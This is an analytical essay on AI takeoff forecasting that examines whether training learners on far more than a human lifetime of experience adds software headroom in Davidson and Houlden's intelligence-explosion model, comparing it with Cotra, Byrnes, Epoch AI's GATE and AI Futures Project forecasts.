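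Players age as they practise, and their results reflect only the combined effect, so a plateau at forty doesn't show that experience stops helping after a couple of decades. If ageing was already making players worse by then, practice was still offsetting the decline. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) found that some abilities begin to decline at around the end of high school, while others don't peak until people are in their forties or later.

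An artificial learner doesn't lose neurons, so the human plateau is poor evidence about where it would level off, but it may have other problems. Roberts and colleagues cite research finding that heavily trained language models are harder to adapt to new tasks, although in their own experiments such models still performed better after further training. Human careers also cover very little of the range in question, since eighty years of experience is only 0.4 OOMs more than thirty, while 3,000 lifetimes is 3.5 OOMs more than one.

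### Has the advantage already been used?

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 85,000 years to read non-stop at 250 words a minute, if a token is three quarters of a word. The training took about 7e23 FLOP, less than the 1e24 FLOP of a human education. Liquid AI trained a model with 2.69 billion parameters on more than twice as much text, using about 5e23 FLOP. Developers have therefore already used roughly the compute of a human education to train on vastly more experience, by making the networks far smaller than a human brain. Neither model could replace an AI researcher, so with present algorithms, shifting a human's compute from size to experience does not produce human expertise.

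Forethought's article on data bottlenecks estimates that today's models learn from 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more tokens than a person ever processes. It describes the models as less sample-efficient than people and predicts that this will still be true when AI first matches human researchers. On that account, AI reaches human level by making up for less efficient learning with far more experience than a person has.

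The article uses the Transformer to show how much depends on that experience. Today's models understand the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code, and the original paper alone would not be enough. If AI researchers invented a successor, no such material would exist for it. The article therefore expects AI to be worse at using its own inventions than the techniques it inherited, and possibly to fall back below human level for a time. It expects this "paradigm tax" to slow a software intelligence explosion, but progress would still accelerate.

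ASARA would presumably rely on experience in the same way. If a lab used 1e28 FLOP and followed the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would get a model with about 9 trillion parameters, trained on 180 trillion tokens, or about a million years of reading. The model would have no shortage of data for its size to correct, so the multiplier of 10 to 100,000 for longer training can't describe an improvement to ASARA as it stands.

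It describes a later learner, which the following table sets beside the ones that exist:

| | About 30 years of experience | 100,000 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Today's algorithms | A weak language model | Today's best models and probably ASARA |
| An algorithm as sample-efficient as the brain's | A human expert | No example |

The first half of Davidson and Houlden's sum goes from ASARA to the human expert. It replaces an algorithm that needs a million years of reading with one that needs thirty years of life, which cuts the compute from 1e28 FLOP to 1e24. The second half includes the step from the human expert to the empty cell, where the lab keeps the brain's way of learning and gives it far more data without using more compute. Counting both steps is legitimate because they are different, but the second depends on an algorithm that is as sample-efficient as the brain's and still improves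 a great deal with thousands of times more data.

Nearly all the experiments on machines concern the top row. They show that loss keeps falling for a very long time when a learner gets little from each token. A learner that gets much more from each data point may have less to gain from the next. That is why the gain from correcting the brain's proportions fell to about 7 times once the calculation allowed for the brain's sample efficiency. Evidence from people covers a few decades at most and includes the effects of ageing. So the evidence that longer training works comes from learners that have already trained for a very long time, and it may not apply to the learner in the forecast.

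Forethought is also unsure how soon such an algorithm would arrive. According to its article, it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time. Training a model from scratch may never be as sample-efficient as human learning, but Forethought thinks other improvements could make up the difference, such as a finished model learning better from material it reads while it works. It expects training to become roughly as sample-efficient as human learning only late in a software intelligence explosion. If so, the gain from longer training could not contribute to the early doublings of software.

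One reader of the article doubted that the explosion could get that far. The reader thought there was a good chance that progress can't accelerate until AI is about as sample-efficient as people, because good research judgement at a moving frontier has to be learned from few examples. In response to a similar worry, the article says AI could work around its weaknesses with constant checking and testing, though this would slow it somewhat. If the reader is right, the AI that sets off the explosion would already combine something like the brain's way of learning with far more than a human lifetime of experience. It would start in the empty cell of the table, and much of the headroom that Davidson and Houlden place ahead of ASARA would already have been used up.

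## Can training get longer while compute is fixed and time is short?

Davidson and Houlden hold compute constant after ASARA arrives, an assumption they call conservative. Real budgets are still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Holding compute constant isolates what software could do alone, but it also means that extra experience can't come from extra chips. Training compute is the FLOP per subjective second multiplied by the experience, so a lab that wants more experience has to use fewer FLOP per subjective second, take compute from other work, or let the run take longer.

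The imaginary cluster of 1e21 FLOP per second could train ASARA, which takes 1e28 FLOP, in 116 days. It could give a brain-like learner a human education, which takes 1e24 FLOP, in 17 minutes.

### A cheaper learner

To fit 3,000 lifetimes of experience into 1e24 FLOP, a lab would have to cut the compute per subjective second from the brain's 1e15 FLOP to about 3e11. The run would still take 17 minutes on the same chips, so neither fixed compute nor a shortage of time rules out longer training.

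The learner doesn't have to be small. In a Mixture of Experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, so the model can have many parameters and still take little compute to train. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) lists this design among the significant improvements to the Transformer.

How much a lab gains by training a smaller model on more text depends on how far the original ratio of text to parameters was from the optimum. Only a learner with a brain's proportions, which has very many parameters for its data, has much to gain. An ASARA trained on 20 tokens per parameter is already close to the optimum. If the lab gave it ten times the text and a tenth of the parameters, the avoidable part of its loss would barely change under the original Chinchilla constants and would rise by about 40 per cent under the 2024 refit.

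### Compute from the rest of the lab

Davidson and Houlden suppose that a lab uses as much compute to run ASARA as it used to train it. If the lab moved all of the running compute into training, it would double the next system's experience, a gain of 0.3 OOMs, but would have no automated researchers left.

Experiments are a larger source of compute for longer training. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they prepared to go public. From those figures and an earlier estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI found that final training runs use less than half of research compute at all three companies. The rest goes to scaling experiments, generating synthetic data and basic research.

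Suppose the lab uses a tenth of its compute for the final run and the rest for experiments. Moving half of the experimental compute to the final run would make that run 5.5 times larger. In the Forethought paper's simulation, with its middle values, halving the compute for experiments slows software progress by about 19 per cent. That slowdown is worth accepting for 0.7 OOMs of extra experience, but the lab can make this move only once, and even moving all the experimental compute would gain only 1 OOM.

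Spending figures suggest a similar ceiling. Epoch AI cites press reports that imply Anthropic's expenses were about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training its models. If Anthropic could have spent the entire amount on training, including what it paid in salaries, its training budget would have been 2.4 times as large.

Generating new experience may also use compute before training begins. So far, developers have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know, for example by filtering web text or paying experts to record their work. Forethought argues that this stops working once the data has to be better than the best humans could produce. AI systems would then have to make better examples themselves, partly by thinking for a long time about each one.

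Generating the training data could use most of the compute budget. Producing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so if a model generates 100 tokens of thought for every token the lab keeps, producing the data for a learner of the same size takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it. Out of a total budget of 1e24 FLOP, only about 3e22 would be left for training. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their assumption of continued returns to effective compute may be aggressive because developers didn't have to spend compute on generating data in the past.

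### A run that takes more calendar time

If the lab kept ASARA's design and gave it ten times as much experience, the run would need 1e29 FLOP and occupy the cluster for more than three years. With Davidson and Houlden's middle values and no ceiling on software, the whole explosion would last about eleven months.

There is a limit on useful run length even without an explosion. Epoch AI points out that a long run loses to a shorter one that starts later, because the later run uses better hardware and better algorithms. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that effective compute per unit of time grows at a continuous rate g. A run of length t must start t before the deadline, so

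effective compute at the deadline ∝ t × e^(−gt)

which is highest when t = 1/g. In Epoch AI's estimate, algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35-fold. Together these make g about 1.4 per year, so the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI also estimates that training times have been growing about 1.4-fold a year and would reach this limit around May 2027, though that date could be off by two years either way.

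In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stops improving and algorithms improve much faster. If ASARA speeds up Epoch AI's threefold annual progress by a factor of eight, g becomes about 8.8 per year and the best run lasts about six weeks. The cluster could perform 3.6e27 FLOP in that time, about a third of the compute used to train ASARA. With a 32-fold speed-up, the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, the best run lasts ten days.

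The formula assumes that each run keeps the algorithm it started with. A lab that could switch to better algorithms mid-run would have less reason to stop. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a simple model of such a lab, in which training never stops and algorithms keep improving, so that after 60 days each FLOP adds four times as much to training as it did on the first day. One learner could then keep accumulating experience, provided it retained what it had already learned through every change of algorithm.

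### Faster progress needs shorter runs

Most forecasters assume that a lab will have to train new systems from scratch at least some of the time. If so, the pace of progress can double only if the lab finds improvements twice as fast and trains each new system in half the time.

Suppose the pace of software progress would double after every N doublings of software if retraining took no time. In the 2025 note, Forethought puts N at very roughly 5. After five doublings, the lab finds improvements twice as fast, but its training runs are as long as before. It can use a sixth doubling to halve their length, by training an equally capable system on half the compute instead of a more capable one on the same compute. So when retraining takes time, the pace doubles after every N + 1 doublings. With N at 5, each doubling of the pace takes about 20 per cent longer than if retraining took no time. If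 N were 1, it would take twice as long.

Davidson and Houlden adopt this as a variant of their simulation. The size of the effect follows from two of its inputs: r, and a parameter p, which is the number of times the pace doubles when research labour doubles. In the simulation,

N = 1 / (p × (1 − 1/r))

| Values at the start of the simulation | N | N + 1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values (r = 1.2, p = 0.3) | 20 | 21 | 5% |
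| A typical accelerating case (r = 2.5, p = 0.3) | 5.6 | 6.6 | 18% |
| Top of both ranges (r = 3.6, p = 0.6) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 43% |

Retraining therefore matters most in the most dramatic scenarios. Accounting for it lowers the probability of at least three years of AI progress in one year from 57 to 56 per cent, of at least ten years in one year from 19 to 17 per cent, and of ten years in four months from 14 to 12 per cent. Davidson and Houlden say readers should take at most one significant figure seriously, and at that precision retraining changes none of these results.

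The first result also barely changes because the variant reduces only the acceleration, not the initial speed-up from ASARA. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making three years of total progress in one year through software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Their middle estimate for the initial speed-up is eight, so progress can exceed that rate without accelerating.

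That assumption is generous because it implies that training runs have already become short enough by the time ASARA arrives to keep up with research moving eight times as fast. Forethought tested the alternative in a spreadsheet, where a system trained for 100 days suddenly automates AI research and software initially doubles about every month. With N at 3, software reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining and in 16 months with it. If the first run lasts 30 days instead, retraining extends the 5 months to 10. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs get shorter beforehand or the lab can make large gains without retraining, such as running its models more efficiently.

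On a cluster of 1e21 FLOP per second, Davidson and Houlden's ASARA takes 116 days to train. Taken at face value, this puts their scenario near the spreadsheet's slow case, where retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long, rather than the mild case their variant describes. A lab that had lengthened its runs to give ASARA more experience would face an even longer delay.

Eth and Davidson are more cautious about whether runs can keep shrinking. They suggest that a lab with a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could use a factor of 3 to shorten its runs and a factor of 10 to train a larger system. If each run takes a fraction k of the time of the last, the total time for infinitely many runs is the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. With a first run of two months, the total is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. But Eth and Davidson concede that a lab might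 need all its efficiency gains to keep r above 1, leaving none to shorten runs.

Shortening a run also requires dividing the work among many chips. The original Transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, while Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 for around two months. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, every added chip increases the data the system must move each second, which limits how many can usefully share a run of a given length. In the extreme case of the 17-minute human education, a million copies could each learn from a different 17 minutes of a life at human speed and pool what they learned, but much of what a person learns later in life depends on what they learned earlier.

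### Algorithms that need a larger scale

Some algorithms help only when developers train with more compute and more data. In the 2026 article, Forethought supposes that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. This would halve r and could prevent the explosion from accelerating at all. Forethought classes this slowdown as a compute bottleneck because it would arise no matter how much data the lab had.

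The published middle value of r, 1.2, already includes a correction for this problem, so halving it to 0.6, which is far too low for acceleration, would count the problem twice. Davidson and Houlden first cut their estimate from 3 to 1.7, based on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI measured efficiency doubling every 9 months during a period of growing compute, while OpenAI measured it doubling every 16 months at a fixed level of capability. Three multiplied by 9/16 is about 1.7. They then reduced the estimate to 1.2 to account for the progress they expect before 2030.

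If they had halved r at that step, as the 2026 article suggests, it would have fallen to 1.5 and then, after the same proportional reduction, to about 1.05, so progress would hardly accelerate even at the start. The forecast is therefore sensitive to a number that rests on two old measurements of image classifiers. Eth and Davidson, who worked separately and started from the constant-hardware problem as a whole, also halve their range, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. They leave open whether growing hardware made advances like the Transformer possible. Experiments in which the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened with compute suggest that hardware growth played some part.

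This problem affects longer training because researchers have to find algorithms that keep improving a model after thousands of lifetimes of training. One full-scale test at 1e28 FLOP would take the whole cluster 116 days. A test at a thousandth of that scale takes under three hours, and Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Such predictions work when performance follows a known curve, but they would miss an algorithm that performs the same as its rival in short runs and better only in long ones.

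### More data on the same compute

Forethought estimated that better-trained learners could gain 10 to 100,000 times. A year later, in a 2026 article, it argued that data quantity can't keep growing by orders of magnitude while training compute stays fixed. It doesn't expect this to hold back an explosion, since software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It even expects a very fast explosion to need less compute per training run. It allows for one exception to the limit on data, in reinforcement learning, where a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets any reward. Rewarding the steps along the way would give the model much more to learn from in each task, but a lab could make that change only once.

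Whether the two claims are compatible depends on how the lab gets the extra experience. Giving the same learner 100,000 times as much experience takes 100,000 times as much compute, which the later argument rules out.

A lab could also train for longer by using compute that earlier efficiency gains have freed up. Suppose its algorithms became as efficient as human learning, so that 1e24 FLOP was enough to train an expert. With ASARA's budget of 1e28 FLOP, it could give a brain-sized learner 10,000 lifetimes of experience without using any more compute. This fits the 2026 argument, but Davidson and Houlden's sum already includes the gain. The compute for those lifetimes comes from the 4 OOMs between ASARA and human learning, so a separate multiplier for longer training would count them twice.

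The remaining possibility is reallocation, where the lab uses the same FLOP to train a smaller learner, or one that needs less compute per data point, on more experience. This gain adds to the 4 OOMs because it comes from better proportions. The amount of data needed isn't unusual for a lab. The well-proportioned learner that uses a human's compute needs 3,000 lifetimes, or about 3e12 data points, while ASARA would already have trained on 1.8e14 tokens.

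Both claims hold only on this reading, and it makes the multiplier a one-time gain. Once the learner has the right balance of size and experience, shifting more compute from size to experience makes it worse. Under the Chinchilla formula, the gain is also largest for small training budgets, so a lab that had to cut its runs drastically to keep up with progress would gain more from reallocation. A learner with human sample efficiency would gain much less.

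The lab would still need the right kind of experience, which also takes time to collect. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras could supply about 300 years of experience in a given job within four months. At that rate, collecting 3,000 lifetimes of experience in the same four months would take about 270,000 people.

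## How do other forecasts treat the same advantage?

Other forecasters compared AI with a human education before Davidson and Houlden did. Anyone who makes that comparison has to decide how to classify the experience an AI gets beyond a human's, and most forecasters have not counted it as software efficiency.

The oldest forecasts did not account for training longer than a human lifetime. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) traces their method to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the number of operations a brain performs per second to predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 1988 Moravec forecast 2010, and he later moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg both settled on the late 2020s. Comparing speeds does not show whether a machine as fast as a brain would need thirty years of experience to become useful or thirty thousand.

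### Extra experience as a cost

Cotra's lifetime anchor takes the length of training into account. Steven Byrnes summarises her calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). She multiplied 1e24 FLOP by a factor for how much less efficiently a computer learns than a brain, with a central value of 1,000, which gives 1e27 FLOP. She then ruled out the scenarios that need the least compute, which raises the median. She chose 1,000 partly because many AI models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

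Long training therefore makes AI more expensive in Cotra's forecast and delays its arrival. Davidson and Houlden treat the same gap as room for improvement. Their 4 OOMs between ASARA and human learning is the same kind of quantity as Cotra's factor of 1,000 (3 OOMs). Someone who thinks machines learn very inefficiently should expect transformative AI to arrive later, but also expect its software to have more room to improve once it does.

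Cotra also considered using less compute per subjective second in order to train for longer. She thought the most plausible way for a lifetime's worth of compute, or not much more, to produce transformative AI was a network that used only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, compared with the brain's 1e15. On a budget of 1e24 FLOP, a model using 1e12 FLOP per subjective second would get 1e12 subjective seconds of experience, or about 1,000 lifetimes. For a human's lifetime compute, the Chinchilla formula gives a learner with 3,000 lifetimes of experience at about 3e11 FLOP per subjective second, which is within her range.

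She thought it "quite unlikely" that such a small model would be enough, because it would have to be "much more efficient than brain architectures discovered by natural selection", and she saw no support for that in other areas of technology. Her judgement counts against the multiplier, but not decisively, because she wrote two years before the Chinchilla experiments and was asking what developers would probably need rather than what the best possible software could do.

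Cotra's other condition was that the model could learn from tasks with a short horizon, where each data point takes only one to ten seconds of experience. A model that predicts text gets feedback on every word, while someone who runs a research project may wait months to find out whether it was a good idea. If each data point takes one second, 1,000 lifetimes of experience contain 1e12 data points. If each takes an hour, they contain about 280 million, which is fewer than the 1e9 that Davidson and Houlden assign to a single human life. Cotra thought that transformative tasks probably had long horizons, so a model might learn much less from 1,000 lifetimes of experience on them than it would on short tasks.

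Byrnes rejects most of this. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the brain runs a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people could understand it, and that nobody has found it yet. He doesn't quite believe these assumptions, and he acknowledges that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected them. If they hold, her evidence about the size and data requirements of neural networks doesn't apply to a brain-like algorithm. Cotra also reasoned that if 1e24 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have done it, since a run of that size cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes dismisses this argument because companies can't run an algorithm that nobody has invented.

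His assumptions are also a problem for Davidson and Houlden, because a brain-like algorithm that need not follow neural network scaling laws need not follow the Chinchilla formula either.

Byrnes also argues that Cotra's factor of 1,000 partly counts the same inefficiency twice. Cotra had supported the factor by noting that manufactured things usually use more energy than their natural counterparts. But Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into the FLOP that a computer would need, so the 1e24 already included the inefficiency of computing in silicon. This objection applies to the comparison with manufactured things but not to Cotra's point about data, because a model that needs a thousand times more examples uses more compute on any hardware.

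Byrnes thinks the right factor is well below 1, at least after engineers have spent a few years improving the first crude versions. He gives the example of a circuit of about thirty neurons in which a wave of activity circulates. A simulation of the circuit has to track every neuron and connection, but a programmer who understands its purpose can replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. By this argument, 1e24 FLOP is more than a well-written program would need. The saving comes from implementing the same lifetime of learning more efficiently, and Byrnes adds no compute for a longer one. He suspects that even thirty years is too long, since the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults.

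### Where the ceiling goes

Cotra's anchor is an estimate of what training requires, so it sets no upper limit on how far software can improve. Tom Davidson needed such a limit for the simulation he introduced in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). In his framework, inspired by Cotra's report, AI capabilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, Davidson used the brain to judge that limit. His median estimate of the compute needed to train human-level AI was 1e36 FLOP, 12 OOMs above human lifetime learning.

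On that approach the brain is itself the limit, and a learner with more than a lifetime of experience has no headroom to claim. Davidson later treated the brain as a stage on the way. In early 2025, in the note on physical limits that he wrote with Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought put a future GPT-6 about 5 OOMs behind human learning and then added a second distance beyond it. Two versions of the note give different figures for the second distance:

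| Version | GPT-6 to human learning (OOMs) | Human learning to the limits (OOMs) | Total (OOMs) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 5 | 4 to 12 | 9 to 17 | 13 |
| Later | 5 | 4 to 10 | 9 to 15 | 12 |

Davidson and Houlden used the later range for the second distance. The note lists the undertrained brain first among the reasons software could go beyond human learning, but gives no separate number for it.

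The same note has a much better argument for a limit on chips. Under Landauer's limit, a physical law, one joule of energy can erase at most 3e20 bits. If a FLOP erases about ten bits, no conventional chip can perform more than 3e19 FLOP per joule. The note puts today's best chips at about 1e13, which leaves room for about 6.5 OOMs of improvement. Readers can check each step against physics or a data sheet. No comparable law supports the software figure, which is about twice as large.

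Eth and Davidson argue that a software limit must exist, because signals can travel only so fast through a chip and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. They give no number for the limit and stress how uncertain its height is, but they see no reason for it to lie just above ASARA. People are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible, and ASARA will probably take orders of magnitude more compute to train than a person uses while growing up. Neither reason depends on learners that train for longer than a lifetime.

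### Three arguments for one number

GATE has a much lower ceiling, measured from early-2025 software. The default is 1e4 (4 OOMs) in the table of settings but 1e5 (5 OOMs) in the explanation beside it, and users can choose anything from 50 to 1e8 (1.7 to 8 OOMs). Epoch AI calls the number "highly speculative" and supports it with three rough, conflicting arguments.

One is the brain comparison, which gives 12 OOMs. Another is theoretical. A mathematical result says that a network needs at least n × d parameters to fit data smoothly, where d is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary. For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, Epoch AI takes n as 1,000 and d as 40, so the smallest suitable network has 40,000 parameters. With 400,000 image patches as training data, the usual formula gives

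6 × 40,000 × 400,000 ≈ 1e11 FLOP

A leading image classifier had taken 4e21 FLOP, about 10 OOMs more. That gap comes from setting n to 1,000, the number of categories in ImageNet, whereas n in the theorem is the number of examples the network has to fit. The standard training set has about 1.3 million images. Using that number gives about 1.6e17 FLOP and shrinks the gap to about 4.4 OOMs.

The remaining argument is historical. Algorithms for language and vision improved by about 0.4 OOMs a year, or about 4 OOMs since 2014, and Epoch AI thinks another 4 are more likely than not. The default is closest to this argument, but the argument is a strange basis for a ceiling, because if software will probably improve by at least 4 OOMs, the limit is probably higher than 4.

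The default also looks low beside Epoch AI's later estimate that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year. At that rate, software would cover 4 OOMs between the start of 2025 and the start of 2029 if nothing slowed it down. In GATE, however, progress slows long before the ceiling, because the growth rate falls in proportion to the OOMs that remain:

| Ceiling above early 2025 (OOMs) | Growth rate after 3 OOMs of progress, as a share of the rate without a ceiling |
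|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 8 | 63% |

Most of these ceilings draw on the same earlier work. Davidson wrote or co-wrote four of the forecasts, including the one with Houlden. GATE uses the brain comparison from his 2023 work, along with its method for estimating the hardware limit and its idea of a compute gap between AI that has a significant economic impact and AI that can do every task. The brain comparison is based on Cotra's lifetime anchor and Carlsmith's 1e15 FLOP per second. So when two of these forecasts agree that software can improve by about 12 more OOMs, the agreement adds very little evidence. The two figures also cover different ranges, since Davidson's 2023 figure ends at human learning, and the 12 in Forethought's note begins at GPT-6 and goes well past human learning.

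The AI Futures Project stopped basing its forecasts on the brain. Its forecasters argue that by 2025 the trend in the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete was better evidence of how much effective compute human-level AI needs. They extrapolate this trend, as measured by the research organisation METR, to find when AI could take over all the coding at a leading company. After AI has automated the rest of AI research, progress in their simulation eventually levels off at "the limits of intelligence".

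Those limits usually make little difference to their results, because they forecast how long AI takes to reach a particular level. They define superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the typical professional. If the limits are well above that level, their exact values hardly matter. These forecasts still measure AI against humans, but they do so to mark milestones and to estimate how quickly AI moves through the human range, not to work out how much compute a perfect learner would need.

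### The GPT-6 assumption

Forethought's estimate of 5 OOMs between GPT-6 and human learning depends on a guess about GPT-6, which did not exist when Davidson and his colleagues wrote. They assumed that it would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2. That put its training compute at 1e29 FLOP, 5 OOMs above the 1e24 FLOP for human learning. GATE puts the largest training run at the time of writing at about 5e25 FLOP, 2,000 times less than the guess for GPT-6.

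OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026, but we can't infer from the name how much compute they took. Epoch AI thought the biggest lab could manage a training run of 1e29 FLOP by the end of the decade, so one in 2026 would have been extraordinary. In *GATE*, Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia H100 chip at about $30,000 and its speed at about 1e15 FLOP per second. To finish 1e29 FLOP in 100 days, a lab would need about 12 million of these chips running at full speed, worth about $350 billion. If the chips lose 30 per cent of their value a year, as *GATE* assumes, the run would use up about $29 billion of hardware, before electricity and buildings. That is more than half of the $50 billion or so that OpenAI has committed to spend on all its compute in 2026. Newer chips would lower the cost, but 1e29 FLOP still looks too high for GPT-6.

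The effect of a smaller run on the estimate is easy to calculate:

| GPT-6 training compute (FLOP) | GPT-6 to human learning (OOMs) | Total headroom, later version (OOMs) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e29 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 1e28 | 4 | 8 to 14 | 11 |
| 1e27 | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |

Whether the lower totals are right depends on how capable the released models are. Davidson and his colleagues assumed that each computation in GPT-6 would be as useful as one in a human brain. If a run of 1e27 FLOP produced a model that good, developers have already made 2 OOMs of the software gains that the note counted as still to come, and the headroom is smaller. If the model is less capable, the ratio of the two training runs, and therefore the table, understates its distance from human learning.

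Davidson and Houlden avoided the problem in the later paper for Forethought by starting from ASARA, which is a level of ability rather than a product. Their estimate of the compute needed to train ASARA can still be wrong, but the definition of ASARA doesn't depend on what a company names its products.

### Compute, data or software

A forecast that doesn't list longer training separately still has to account for its effects. Eth and Davidson write that researchers improve AI by using "more computational power (and more data)" and by developing better software, which includes techniques for getting high-quality data. Under this division, training on a thousand lifetimes of ordinary experience counts as more compute, while a better curriculum counts as better software.

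Forethought's note on physical limits, which Davidson co-wrote with two others the same spring, puts the brain's shortage of data under software. Eth and Davidson are explaining past progress, in which data and compute grew together, while the note is about what a perfect learner could do with a fixed amount of compute. Both bear on the debate about whether software alone could drive an explosion, and a reader who takes the definition from Eth and Davidson and the headroom from the note will include gains that the definition rules out.

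Epoch AI treats longer training almost entirely as compute. In GATE, society keeps adding effective compute to its largest training run, which never restarts, so the total grows by whatever society allocates to training at each moment. A model that trains for longer improves only because it has used more FLOP. Epoch AI's researchers acknowledge that they leave out the availability and quality of data. They also acknowledge that using one number for all algorithmic progress obscures how an improvement can help more at one scale than at another, and how matching an existing model with less compute differs from building a better one. Both distinctions matter for longer training, because its value depends on the training budget and Davidson and Houlden count it as an upward gain.

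GATE does have a place for overtraining a model to make it cheaper to run, and for the reverse, in which a lab saves on training and lets the model think for longer on each question. Epoch AI writes the trade as

capability = training compute × (extra running compute)^(1/m)

where m is between 1 and 2 on the available evidence and 2 by default. With m at 2, a model trained on 1e30 FLOP that gets 100 times as much running compute performs like one trained on 1e31. Individual techniques for making this trade run out after one or two OOMs, and combinations of them rarely exceed a few. Long training of this kind moves a lab along a curve of constant capability. It never raises the ceiling.

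The AI Futures Project implicitly assumes in its model that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms, so data never runs short while algorithms improve. Its forecasters know this is a simplification. Eli Lifland moved his own median from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to account for possible mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks it leaves out. He expects that modelling data explicitly would delay the forecast "a bit", at least if developers can't rely on synthetic data.

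His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo suggests a source of experience missing from Davidson and Houlden's list. He thinks poor data efficiency and the inability to keep learning after training are especially plausible limitations of current AI, and he wouldn't be surprised if progress on both had covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. But he thinks a company might make up for the shortfall by learning from all the working copies of its AI. A million copies each working for one day would accumulate about 2,700 years of experience, or ninety human lifetimes.

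Gathering this experience takes little extra compute, because the copies would be doing useful work anyway. But training on everything they did would take about three times as much compute as the work itself. A lab would therefore have to pick out the small part worth learning from, which is partly a software problem.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), an earlier forecast from the same group, holds training compute constant, as Davidson and Houlden do. Its central estimate is that getting from AI that outperforms the best human programmers at a leading company to superintelligence takes about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next, then divided by the speed-up from AI researchers. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much better than a brain a learner could be. Longer training can affect the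 result only by changing the forecasters' judgements of how long a step would take, and nobody can separate its effect from the other reasons for those judgements.

Only Forethought's own work treats longer training as extra software headroom, and only Davidson and Houlden give it a number.

| Forecast | Ceiling on software | Link to human learning | Where longer training goes |
|---|---|---|---|
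| Cotra's lifetime anchor (2020) | Not a ceiling; an estimate of what training requires | 1e24 FLOP, times about 1,000 for inefficiency | Compute, as an added cost |
| Byrnes (2021) | No figure | Expects to need less than 1e24 FLOP | Nowhere; a lifetime may be more than enough |
| Davidson's framework (2023) | About 12 OOMs, going by GATE's account | Human learning marks the limit | Compute |
| Forethought's note on physical limits (2025) | 12 or 13 OOMs beyond GPT-6 | 5 OOMs to reach it, then 4 to 10 or 4 to 12 beyond | Software, with no separate figure |
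| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Exists, with no figure; probably well above ASARA | One reason to expect a high limit | Compute for more data, software for better data |
| *GATE* (2025) | 4 or 5 OOMs above early 2025, adjustable from 1.7 to 8 | One of three rough arguments | Compute; the supply of data is left out |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) | Not needed for the method | Human research time between milestones | Nowhere explicit |
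| AI Futures Project (2025) | "The limits of intelligence", which rarely affect the result much | Human ability sets the milestones | Data, which keeps pace with algorithms |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 6 to 16 OOMs beyond ASARA | 2 to 6 OOMs to reach it, then 4 to 10 beyond | Software, as a gain of 10 to 100,000 times |

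## How much does the choice change the forecast?

Davidson and Houlden put a number on longer training, so anyone can remove it from their calculation and rerun the simulation. Removing it hardly changes their main result, that a software intelligence explosion would probably fit more than three years of AI progress into one. But it could reduce their estimated chance of fitting ten years into one, which is about 20 per cent, by more than half.

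### Seven guesses and a cut

The Forethought paper lists these gains over human learning. A factor of 3 is about half an OOM.

| Source of the gain | Multiplier | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training (the undertrained brain) | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
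| Improvements of the kind that separate one person from another | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Total | | 4 to 14 |

Davidson and Houlden first gave the total as 4 to 12 OOMs, then cut the upper end to 10 because 12 seemed extremely high and they suspected some double counting. A reader later added up the column and got 14. Davidson agreed and corrected the sum, but kept the upper end at 10. The cut therefore grew from 2 OOMs to 4 while the reasons for it stayed the same, so the 10 looks more like a judgement about what is believable than a figure calculated from the list.

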